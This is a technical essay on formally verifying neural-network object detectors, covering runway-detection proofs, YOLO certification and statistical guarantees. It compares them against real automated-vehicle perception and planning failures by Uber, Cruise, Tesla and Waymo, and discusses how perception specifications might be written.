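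Cohen and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values. Networks usually receive values from 0 to 1, which stand for grey levels 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file. On that scale, the white noise in the 97.2% result is about a tenth of one grey level, and it would be smaller still if the values ran from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so the original is the only image in the certified set that such a file could hold. Shrinking a larger frame can produce fractional levels, though, so the set is not entirely artificial. The changes in the brightness results are one or two grey levels, which is large enough for a camera to record.

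Failures were more common far from the runway. With a brightness change of just 0.002, half a grey level, the guaranteed IoU for one distant view fell to 0.34. Part of the reason is probably that the same error in pixels lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. The true boxes in these images cover between 70 and 706 pixels. If a box 10 pixels wide and 7 tall is three pixels too high, its IoU is 0.4, below the threshold t of 0.5, so it fails. For a box 32 wide and 22 tall, the same error leaves an IoU of 0.76. Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance the detector should be stable and with what threshold. They used the customary 0.5 in their proofs and had not derived it from what a safe landing requires.

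### From the runway to its corners

The box is only an intermediate result. In a design by the avionics company Daedalean, a second network takes the part of the image around the box and locates the runway's four corners, which the system uses to calculate the aircraft's position. In 2023, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified networks for this second task. The networks used the U-Net architecture, which was developed for segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in an image.

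Cohen and colleagues combined the two sets of results by taking the smaller tolerance in each case. For white noise, the first stage was stable on all test images up to 0.0002 but the second only up to 0.00000001, so the combined tolerance is 0.00000001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than three millionths of a grey level. The combined tolerance for brightness is 0.00005, about a hundredth of a grey level.

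They call the combination naive, and even these figures may be too generous. The first proof allows the box to move until its IoU falls to 0.5, and a box that far off could crop out part of the runway before the image reaches the second network. The second proof covers changes in brightness, contrast and noise, but not a badly placed crop. Their combined table also lists tolerances at which each stage passes on 80% of images. If both stages are tested on the same images, they may both pass on as few as 60% of them.

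### Larger detectors

The YOLO network in the 2025 competition is closer to a real detector because it outputs hundreds of candidates with scores and classes. Its designers replaced most of the original YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one and trained it on deliberately disturbed images, which tends to make a network more robust. The property requires that, for every allowed change to an image, at least one candidate box still matches the same object with a confidence score above a threshold.

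Of the 72 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 61, NeuralSAT 52 and PyRAT 40, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 72. NNV reported 71 proofs, but some may come from its statistical method, so 61 is the safer count. Kaulen and colleagues don't say how large the allowed changes were, which makes the result hard to interpret. The property also applies to the raw candidate boxes, before non-maximum suppression. A network could satisfy it and still lose the correct box, because suppression could delete that box in favor of a higher-scoring one in the wrong place.

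Two other detection sets in the same competition had less reassuring results. Two tools entered the first, where only two input numbers could vary, and each proved 11 properties and refuted 28. The second used a network with about 1.2 million input values, roughly as many as a working detector receives, and the same two tools found counterexamples to all six properties.

In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) criticise the competition's YOLO problems for targeting particular candidates rather than the detector's final answer. Their own method covers more of the steps that produce that answer. It works backwards from box corners to the network's offsets, which avoids approximating the formulas in between, and finds the exact range of the IoU by checking at most 169 combinations of coordinates. It also tracks every candidate that might have the highest score. If one box's score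 lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could be highest, so both must have the right class and enough overlap.

They tested an SSD detector and small versions of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, each on 50 images that it already got right. On runway images of 128 by 128 pixels, they proved the YOLOv3 detector correct on all 50 for brightness changes up to 0.1, on 42 for changes up to 0.3 and on 12 for changes up to 1. They proved the SSD detector correct on 40 images at 0.1 and nine at 0.3. In almost all the other cases, the verifier found a counterexample rather than timing out. In one counterexample for YOLOv3, the IoU dropped from 0.89 to 0.11.

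If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, which anyone would notice. This is a large advance on the 2024 runway study, but brightness changes are much easier to verify than white noise. When all pixels shift together, the altered images form a single line that the verifier can cut into short pieces, whereas white noise on a colour image of this size has 49,152 values that vary independently. Even with brightness, proofs for the YOLOv3 detector at a change of 0.1 took a little over three minutes per image on average.

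To achieve these gains, Brückner and colleagues replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to verify, and they considered only images with a single object. In that case, non-maximum suppression amounts to picking the highest-scoring box. They leave its behaviour with several objects to future work. Newer YOLO versions contain components that are still hard to verify with current tools.

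An alternative is to train the detector to be easier to verify. Nirala and Sarkar did this in 2025 for a runway detector based on YOLOv2, by computing interval bounds during training and penalising the network when the bounds were too wide. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of robust training for detectors, describes that work and concludes that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detection models and datasets.

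These proofs also consider only one kind of change at a time, whereas a cloud passing in front of the sun can change brightness and contrast together. The same limit applies to simpler networks. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) covers three kinds of change to the input of a prototype Airbus classifier and leaves simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast to future work. *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* (Luo, Ma and Han, 2023) proposes test problems for detection and segmentation in driving, including disturbances confined to one patch of the image. A patch might represent a sticker on a sign or dirt on a lens, neither of which resembles faint noise over the whole frame.

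### Statistical guarantees for full-size detectors

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound calculations for a full-size YOLO network, which takes 640-by-640-pixel images, may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. They therefore settled for a statistical guarantee. Their method runs the detector on thousands of randomly disturbed copies of an image and estimates a range for every output number. An exact solver then checks non-maximum suppression for all outputs within those ranges, including swaps like the one in the pedestrian example.

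The method was tested on eight medium and large YOLO models and 100 photographs containing more than 520 objects, with noise of up to one or two grey levels per pixel. With 37,000 samples per image, it can establish with 98% confidence that random noise of this kind makes an object disappear at most 2% of the time. In a check using a million random disturbances, for every model at least 98.6% of the certified detections held up.

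This is the only guarantee described here that covers an unmodified, full-size detector together with its non-maximum suppression. It is much weaker than a proof, because random noise may almost never produce the particular pattern that makes the detector miss a pedestrian, so a detector can pass even though such a pattern exists. A 2% miss rate is also not small for a camera that records ten frames a second, since it would allow one miss every five seconds on average. A tracker could probably bridge scattered misses, but the guarantee does not cover how misses are spread over time.

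Other statistical methods change what the guarantee applies to. *Detection as Regression* (2020) introduced median smoothing, which runs a detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. A slight change to the image can move the median only a limited distance, which gives a certificate for the smoothed detector but not the original. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction to YOLO runway detectors. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on labelled images to add a margin to its predictions, so that a chosen share of future correct answers falls within the margin. This works only if the future images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

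Where none of this is practical, developers search for counterexamples instead. In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) wanted to verify a YOLO-type detector that finds walls in an underwater robot's sonar images but lacked the computing power for a complete proof. They treated a property as satisfied if an automated attack failed to find a counterexample within two minutes. The search produced useful examples for retraining, but a failed attack does not prove that the property holds.

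### What each proof leaves out

The best white-noise result in the runway study is roughly that, for 35 clear-weather images of one runway, no change of up to a tenth of a grey level per pixel brings the IoU of the network's only box below 0.5. The proof covers only those 35 images and their slightly altered versions, which leave out most of what happens during a landing.

A proof for one frame does not carry over to the next. An aircraft on approach moves several metres between frames, which shifts the edges of the runway in the image and can change the pixels along them by dozens of grey levels, beyond the range the proof covers. None of these proofs covers a sequence of frames or a tracker.

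These proofs also consider only one object at a time. The runway proofs assume exactly one runway, and the competition's YOLO property requires only that some box finds the chosen object. If that object is a pedestrian, a detector could satisfy the property while reporting a second pedestrian who isn't there, or while missing a real one standing beside the first. Non-maximum suppression matters most in crowded scenes, and only the statistical method of Liu and colleagues deals with it there.

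Finally, the percentages describe test sets. Each certificate is a proof about one image, but "97.2% of images" is a sample result and can mislead if the sample is narrow. *LARD 2.0* (2026), the successor to the dataset used in the runway study, draws on five sources of images and adds a band of approach positions around the original ones. An engineer who wanted the same assurance for those images would have to run the verifier on every one.

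## How does perception fail on real roads, and would those proofs have helped?

Proofs about detectors guard against one kind of failure, in which a slight change to an image makes a correct bounding box vanish, shift or change class. Accident investigators, regulators and manufacturers have described in some detail how automated vehicles have failed on public roads, and very few of the failures they describe are clearly of this kind.

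A failure can begin at any step between the sensors and the brakes. Take the pedestrian stepping off the kerb again:

- In a detection error, the detector reports nothing where she is standing, or puts the box somewhere else.
- In a classification error, the box is in the right place but the label is wrong.
- In a tracking error, the tracker drops her, or loses the record of where she has been, while the sensors still register her.
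- In an interpretation error, the system has the right objects in the right places but misjudges what they are doing or about to do, for instance by predicting that she will wait.
- In a planning error, the planner has an accurate description of the scene and drives on anyway.

In each case below, a robustness proof would have helped only if two conditions held. The vehicle's input had to be plausibly close enough to a test image or scan for the proof to cover it, and the proved condition (an unchanged class or enough overlap with the true box) had to rule out what happened. The analysis makes the generous assumption that engineers had completed a proof for every image and laser scan in their test set.

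### A pedestrian without a past

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the ten seconds before impact. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it logged no sensor or system failure. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). From then on, the system always detected an object at her position, but it kept changing the object's label.

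| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
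| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The system never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. The label changes did so much damage because the path-prediction software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It treated an "other" object with no history as stationary, and it could assume by default that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Although the sensors located Herzberg at successive points across the road, the software had almost no record that she was crossing it.

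A correct label would have helped only if it had persisted, because Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks and could predict a crossing only after continuously classifying someone as a pedestrian. "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," investigators wrote, as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

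The planner then made things worse by delaying the braking. With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer steer around her, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was any need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or to increase braking very abruptly. An emergency triggered one second of "action suppression", in which the car held off braking while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. When the second ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision. The system was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

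The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres per second. Braking at Uber's own limit would have stopped it in about 29 metres, or about 42 metres if the braking built up as gradually as the rules required.

Detection worked from the start, but classification, tracking and planning all failed. A robustness proof would have helped little. The car travelled two metres every tenth of a second, too far for a proof about one scan to apply to the next. A local robustness proof for the scan at 4.2 seconds would only have shown that small changes to the scan did not alter the wrong label, "vehicle". A property that required the correct label would already have been false for the unperturbed scan, so an ordinary test on that scan would have exposed the error just as well.

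The switching labels do look like fragility, though. Herzberg was doing the same thing throughout, yet her label changed several times in about a second. A steadier classifier would have preserved some of her position history, but it is doubtful that this would have saved her, because whenever the label held from one update to the next, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. The system most obviously lacked a rule in its ordinary code to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. Engineers could have specified and tested this without verifying any network, and Uber made the change after the crash.

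### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' reports into a single timeline.

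The taxi began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. It kept tracking her as she walked across its lane, and it sped up throughout because a learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The taxi's predicted paths for her and the other car, a Nissan, were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for possible collisions between other road users. A camera on the taxi recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did.

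The tracker lost her about a second after the Nissan hit her, and detected her only intermittently from then on. She entered the taxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact. Instead, the taxi sped up slightly and sent its first braking command half a second later, in response to unidentified "occupied space" in front of it.

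The most harmful error came next, when the collision software classified the taxi's front-on collision with her as a side impact. She was so close to the taxi that its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over, so the taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The taxi stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against her. No component had identified a person under the car, and without the wheel slip the taxi might have driven on for up to 100 feet.

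Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this is an insufficiency in the ISO sense. Accounts of the report differ on how well perception did. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That finding fits the first half-minute but not the last two seconds. Exponent also concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. But Koopman quotes a passage in which Exponent lists the taxi's failure to anticipate the pedestrian moving into its lane as a contributing factor.

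A test set is unlikely to contain a person lying half under the bumper, and adding faint noise to ordinary street scenes will never produce such an image. The output condition doesn't fit this failure either, because the detector was right about her for most of the approach, and a proof that it would stay right on similar frames could have been true. The missing property spans several seconds and involves more than the detector. If the system has tracked a person up to the edge of the car and then lost her, the car must not move until something has established where she is. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

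### Glare, dust and smoke

The case most like a robustness failure involves Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise it. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

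NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the cameras were working, but glare or airborne material such as dust had obscured their view. Tesla's software includes a function meant to detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the function either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In the crashes that came to light during the investigation, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the function might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

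NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective. In July 2026 it sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, how long FSD takes to recognise that its view has deteriorated, and which conditions it cannot recognise. The answers would be valuable to anyone writing a specification.

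Glare, like the disturbances in robustness proofs, changes the pixels but not the scene. However, the proofs cover a much milder change. Suppose a dark car has a grey level of 40 and the road behind it 90, on a scale from 0 to 255. If every pixel gets 25 levels brighter, as in the best recent brightness proofs, the values become 65 and 115, and the car stands out as clearly as before. If low sun adds 230 levels to that part of the frame, both values reach the maximum of 255, and the car can't be distinguished from the road.

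At that point the frame is identical to one of an empty road in the same glare. A detector is a function, so it must give the same output for both, and neither training nor proof can change that. The only correct output is that it cannot see that part of the road. The robustness specifications for detectors don't include that output. They require the detector to keep reporting the original box, which is the wrong requirement here. FSD needed a guarantee that it would recognise a view too poor to drive by and warn the driver early enough to act.

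Stronger robustness might still have helped a little. Glare and dust often build up over several frames, and a detector certified as robust to large, local changes in brightness might have kept detecting the vehicle ahead for longer. NHTSA's summary does not describe the images closely enough to tell how many of the nine crashes this would have affected.

Smoke is a harder condition to classify. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Zoox, a robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026. Smoke can hide whatever is behind it, as fog does, but it can also reflect laser pulses and appear to a lidar as a solid object. A robotaxi "confused by smoke" might be missing a real obstacle or braking for one that isn't there, and ruling out each failure would require proving a different property.

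### Cones, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's cars drove into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on one day, after passing signs that announced the closed ramps. On 18 May, seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

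That "and/or" covers two different failures. Perception may have failed to recognise the zone, or the planner may have ranked another hazard above it after the system recognised it. The software update changed both recognition and priorities, so it doesn't show which failure occurred. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, is quoted in The Washington Times (2026) as saying that it "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. His account suggests that the software was reacting to something, but doesn't identify what.

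The cars' path between the cones is consistent with a detector that found every cone and a system that treated each one as an object to steer around. A row of cones and the signs before it show that the lane is closed, but a list of correctly boxed cones does not include that information. A detector could therefore satisfy a robustness property on every cone in every frame while the car drove into the roadworks.

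The update did not end the problem. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway trips nationwide. There were no injuries or collisions. Waymo filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, with no software fix ready.

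The other recall Waymo filed that day concerned junctions where a person directs traffic, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also reports. Rivers describes cars that "failed to stay stopped" for police hand signals. The phrase suggests they had stopped correctly and then set off too soon. A car might do that because its software misread a gesture, or because it read the gesture correctly but gave priority to a green light. Waymo had already released an update for this problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

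A robustness proof would at most have shown that the system still classifies the officer as a "pedestrian" when faint noise is added to its input. It would not have covered what a raised palm means or how long the instruction lasts after the officer lowers the arm.

### Seeing correctly and driving on

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm began to drive on while children might still have been crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the cause to a software release of 20 August 2025. A feature in its cars keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. It then sometimes determined that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the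 path.

According to Waymo, the cars had detected the bus and were already yielding to it. The software misinterpreted what the bus was about to do, it said, and the planner prioritized getting out of the way over staying put. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it replaced the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles that November.

Photographs of school buses with flashing lights are easy to collect, so this time the cars' inputs might well have been close to a test image. That would not have helped, because every robustness property of the detector could have held, before and after the August release, while the cars drove past the buses. If the release did not change the detector's weights or arithmetic, any existing proofs would have remained valid.

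Whether the repair worked is disputed. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations after the update and that NHTSA has opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy is adequate. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The NTSB is separately investigating a January incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

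Wilson adds that in at least one of the violations, a human remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus. A car can pass a school bus for several unrelated reasons, so Waymo may have corrected the fault it described without removing the hazard. A proof that the August fault could not recur would not rule out the other causes either.

An even plainer example of a planning failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and continued at a lower speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo left the detector as it was and narrowed the ODD, keeping the fleet away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

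### The properties that were missing

The table applies the two-part test to the seven cases with enough detail to judge.

| Case | Type of failure | Input close to a test image? | Would the proved output condition have excluded it? | Property needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Classification, tracking, planning | No | No, the label was already wrong | A change of label never erases an object's past positions |
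| Cruise, San Francisco | Tracking, interpretation | No | No | The car stays still until it has located a person it lost close by |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Detection, and no timely warning of a degraded view | Only in mild glare | Possibly, for a few more frames | The system warns the driver in good time when its view is too poor |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Unsettled: perception, planning or both | Unlikely | No, a car can detect every cone and still enter | The planned path never enters a closed lane |
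| Waymo, hand signals | Unsettled: interpretation or planning | Unlikely | No | The car stays stopped until the officer releases it |
| Waymo, school buses | Interpretation, planning | Quite possibly | No, the car was already yielding to the bus | The car stays stopped while the bus's lights flash or its arm is out |
| Waymo, flooded road | Planning | Possibly | No, the car had detected the water | The car stops short of water that may be too deep |

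Some of the missing properties are much easier to write than others. The Uber, school-bus and flood properties can refer to what perception has already reported, such as a label, a flashing light or a patch of water, so engineers can state them exactly and check them with the methods they use for other software. The rest depend on terms such as "closed lane", "releases" and "too poor", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

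Seven incidents can't show how common each type of failure is. Investigators pick serious or embarrassing events, and manufacturers write their own recall reports. NHTSA suspects it has not seen all the relevant Tesla crashes, because limits in the company's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. The Waymo incidents also come from a fleet that, by the company's count, has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Nobody files a report when a detector misses a pedestrian for two frames and the tracker fills the gap.

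### Where small changes do matter

Small changes to an image can defeat these networks, as the verifiers' counterexamples for traffic-sign and runway networks showed. Defenders of robustness proofs can fairly reply that the absence of such errors from crash reports is weak evidence that they play no part in crashes. An investigator would have to rerun the detector on slightly altered copies of the recorded frames to find out, and Waymo's recall reports contain no such analysis.

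Deliberate attacks strengthen the reply. Researchers have made a network misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it. A harmful pattern that appeared by chance once in a billion frames would be irrelevant to ordinary driving, but an attacker can create it on purpose. Road miles and random tests are poor protection against someone who searches for the worst case. A proof rules out the worst case within the range of changes it covers, but a proof that covers only faint noise doesn't apply to stickers.

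Fragility may also have contributed to the accidents. Cruise's system classified the pedestrian correctly on some frames in the last two seconds and lost her on others, and Uber's system kept switching labels. When detections come and go like this, the object is often close to the detector's threshold, where a small change in the image can change the result. Training a network to be robust tends to move correct answers further from the threshold, which should reduce the flicker, but it can also make wrong answers more stable.

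A manufacturer could measure how common this is by taking the recorded frames around each lost detection, adding a grey level or two of noise, and counting how often the missing object is detected again.

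## Which images should a proof cover?

Engineers want a proof to cover every image within the operational design domain that shows a pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for that set. Proofs built around test images would very probably have covered neither the lidar scans of Elaine Herzberg crossing a dark road nor the camera images of a woman half under a Cruise taxi, though a pedestrian detector ought to get both right.

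### Why nobody can write the condition

A formula that defines which images show a pedestrian would have to classify any grid of pixel values correctly. It would therefore be a perfect pedestrian detector, and a manufacturer could install it in the car instead of the neural network. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make this argument about stop signs.

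In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) concluded that a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a task that imitates human perception. They contrast detection with automatic emergency braking, whose goal can be stated in one line: a moving car must stay more than a set minimum distance from every obstacle. That goal constrains the car but doesn't specify which images the detector must handle.

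Seshia and colleagues were also surprised at how little researchers had written about specifications, given the growing interest in verification. Others have repeated the complaint since. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic for image recognition, because people use deep learning for exactly the tasks they can't define mathematically. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which engineers train a network because they lack a definition of the task, then need that definition to verify the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, add that even the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise definition. In June 2026, *Scaling Neural Network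 Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* still described local robustness as the most widely studied property.

A proof that covers only some of the images that show a pedestrian is still worth having, because its guarantee holds for those images. The practical problem is to describe a large, relevant subset without including images that show no pedestrian.

### The trouble with small pixel changes

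Local robustness covers only a *ball* around one labelled image, with a radius equal to the largest change allowed in any pixel. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) aimed to cover all "reasonable" inputs, but that set was too difficult to define even for handwritten digits. It used balls around test images instead, assuming that anything close to a test image is also reasonable. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives the same reason for the field's emphasis on robustness, which remains well defined where other specifications are impractical.

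A small ball contains no new pose, coat, weather or viewpoint, and making it bigger doesn't help. Suppose a pedestrian in a plain coat of grey level 60 stands in front of a plain road of grey level 120. If she moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edges of her coat change by 60 levels, so the ball needs a radius of at least 60 to include the new image. But a radius of 30 is enough to include an image in which coat and road are both at level 90, which makes her invisible. Any ball large enough to include her one-pixel move therefore also includes images of an empty road.

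Small balls avoid this but leave out almost all inputs. Geng and colleagues call the approach an "extremely overfitted" way to learn a specification, because it memorises a few examples and their immediate surroundings. Their example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. In one slice of its input space, balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the right advice is "weak left". An image has thousands of times as many input values as ACAS Xu, and a test set samples the space of images far more thinly.

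### Changes with a physical meaning

Another option is to vary something physical and let the pixels follow. If T(x₀, κ) is the image that results from applying a change of size κ to a photograph x₀, the input condition becomes

all images T(x₀, κ) with κ in a stated range.

The brightness proofs for detectors are a simple case. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) varies brightness from 50% to 150% of the original and applies several degrees of vertical motion blur. An engineer can compare such ranges with the images a camera produces on the road, but can hardly do so with a change of 0.0004 in every pixel.

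*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended this to camera movements. When a camera turns, simple geometry determines where each point in the old picture appears in the new one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of one degree shifts the centre of the picture by about 17 pixels. The whole set of images depends on one number, the angle, even though individual pixel values can change completely. In one of the paper's examples, a pixel on a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through ten degrees.

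The verifier needs bounds on each pixel as a function of that angle. The method first samples some angles and fits straight lines just below and above the sampled values. The pixel value might cross these lines between samples, so the method calculates how fast the value can change, works out the furthest it could cross, and moves the lines outward by that amount. This gives sound bounds that an existing verifier can use. Durand and colleagues report running times up to 89% shorter than an earlier method's and bounds up to 7% tighter. They also applied the method to networks from the annual verification competition and found systematic weaknesses to camera movement.

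The geometry also requires that the scene be essentially flat, like a road marking or a traffic sign, that the lens distortion be known, and that nothing come between the camera and the object as the viewpoint changes. Scenes with depth also work if the camera only turns, but not if it moves sideways, because sideways movement reveals surfaces that the photograph didn't record. Even a turn brings a strip of new scenery into view at the edge, which appears black in the examples. Each proof still starts from a single photograph, so it covers camera movement but not changes in a pedestrian's pose or clothing.

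### Learning to recognise the condition

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise the input condition, such as a road bending right, instead of defining it from a photograph. They studied an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs a heading and the next point on the road for the car to drive towards. A typical requirement was that the Audi network should never output a point far to the left when the road bends right.

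"The road bends right" has no definition in pixels, so researchers trained a small extra network, a *characteriser*, to output yes or no for whether the road bends right. It reads the values of neurons in one of the Audi network's last layers instead of the image. The verifier checks whether any combination of values in that layer makes the characteriser output "yes" while the Audi network steers far left. The problem is small enough to solve because the verifier can ignore all the earlier layers.

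If the neurons could take any value, the verifier would find combinations that no road image produces. The team therefore recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training images, and in some cases the differences between neighbouring neurons, and limited the search to those ranges. In the car, a monitor would raise a warning whenever a value left its range, because the proof would no longer apply.

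They used data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove the requirement about steering far left, on condition that the monitor raises no alarm. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For another condition, traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance, probably because a network trained to find the way ahead discards information about that traffic before its last layers. The method can therefore express only conditions that the network under test already represents.

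The proof also assumes the characteriser is right about every possible image. Cheng and colleagues accept that it won't be, and offer a statistical guarantee instead. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it, the claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the training images it misses are safe too. This probability can be high even for a poor characteriser when the condition is rare. If 2% of images show a sharp bend and the characteriser misses half of them, γ is 1% and the claim holds with probability 99%, although the proof covers only half of the sharp bends.

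### Every scene a simulator can render

A simulator starts from a description of a scene, so it never has to recognise anything. Seshia and colleagues proposed to state properties over such descriptions, which list the road users, their positions and the weather, and to treat the image as the output of a rendering function. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, turned the idea into a form of specification. If s is a scene description, g the simulator and p the perception network, the requirement is that

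for every scene s, the distance between s and p(g(s)) is at most ε.

The network must recover the scene s from its image, to within a tolerance ε. Engineers can drop irrelevant details and require only, say, the number and positions of pedestrians. The ground truth is known because s records where everyone is. A proof would cover every scene the simulator could produce, while simulator testing checks only the scenes somebody chose to run.

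To prove this, engineers must put the simulator into the same mathematical form as the network, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues left to future work. Their example replaces the simulator with a short script that draws white one-pixel obstacles on a black square. The network must order a change of direction if any obstacle lies in the bottom half. A 9-by-9 picture has 2⁸¹ versions, about 2 × 10²⁴, but the condition "some pixel in the bottom half is white" needs no simulator. The paper sets up the problem and defers the experimental results.

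*Tiler*, an algorithm from *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), proved error bounds for a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from its image. It divides the possible camera positions into small tiles, encloses all the images from each tile in a box of pixel ranges, and uses an ordinary robustness verifier to bound the network's answers for that box. Suppose a tile covers offsets from 0.50 to 0.52 metres and the answers lie between 0.47 and 0.56. The error is then at most 0.06 metres anywhere in the tile. Local robustness checks are useful here because the boxes together cover the images from every possible position.

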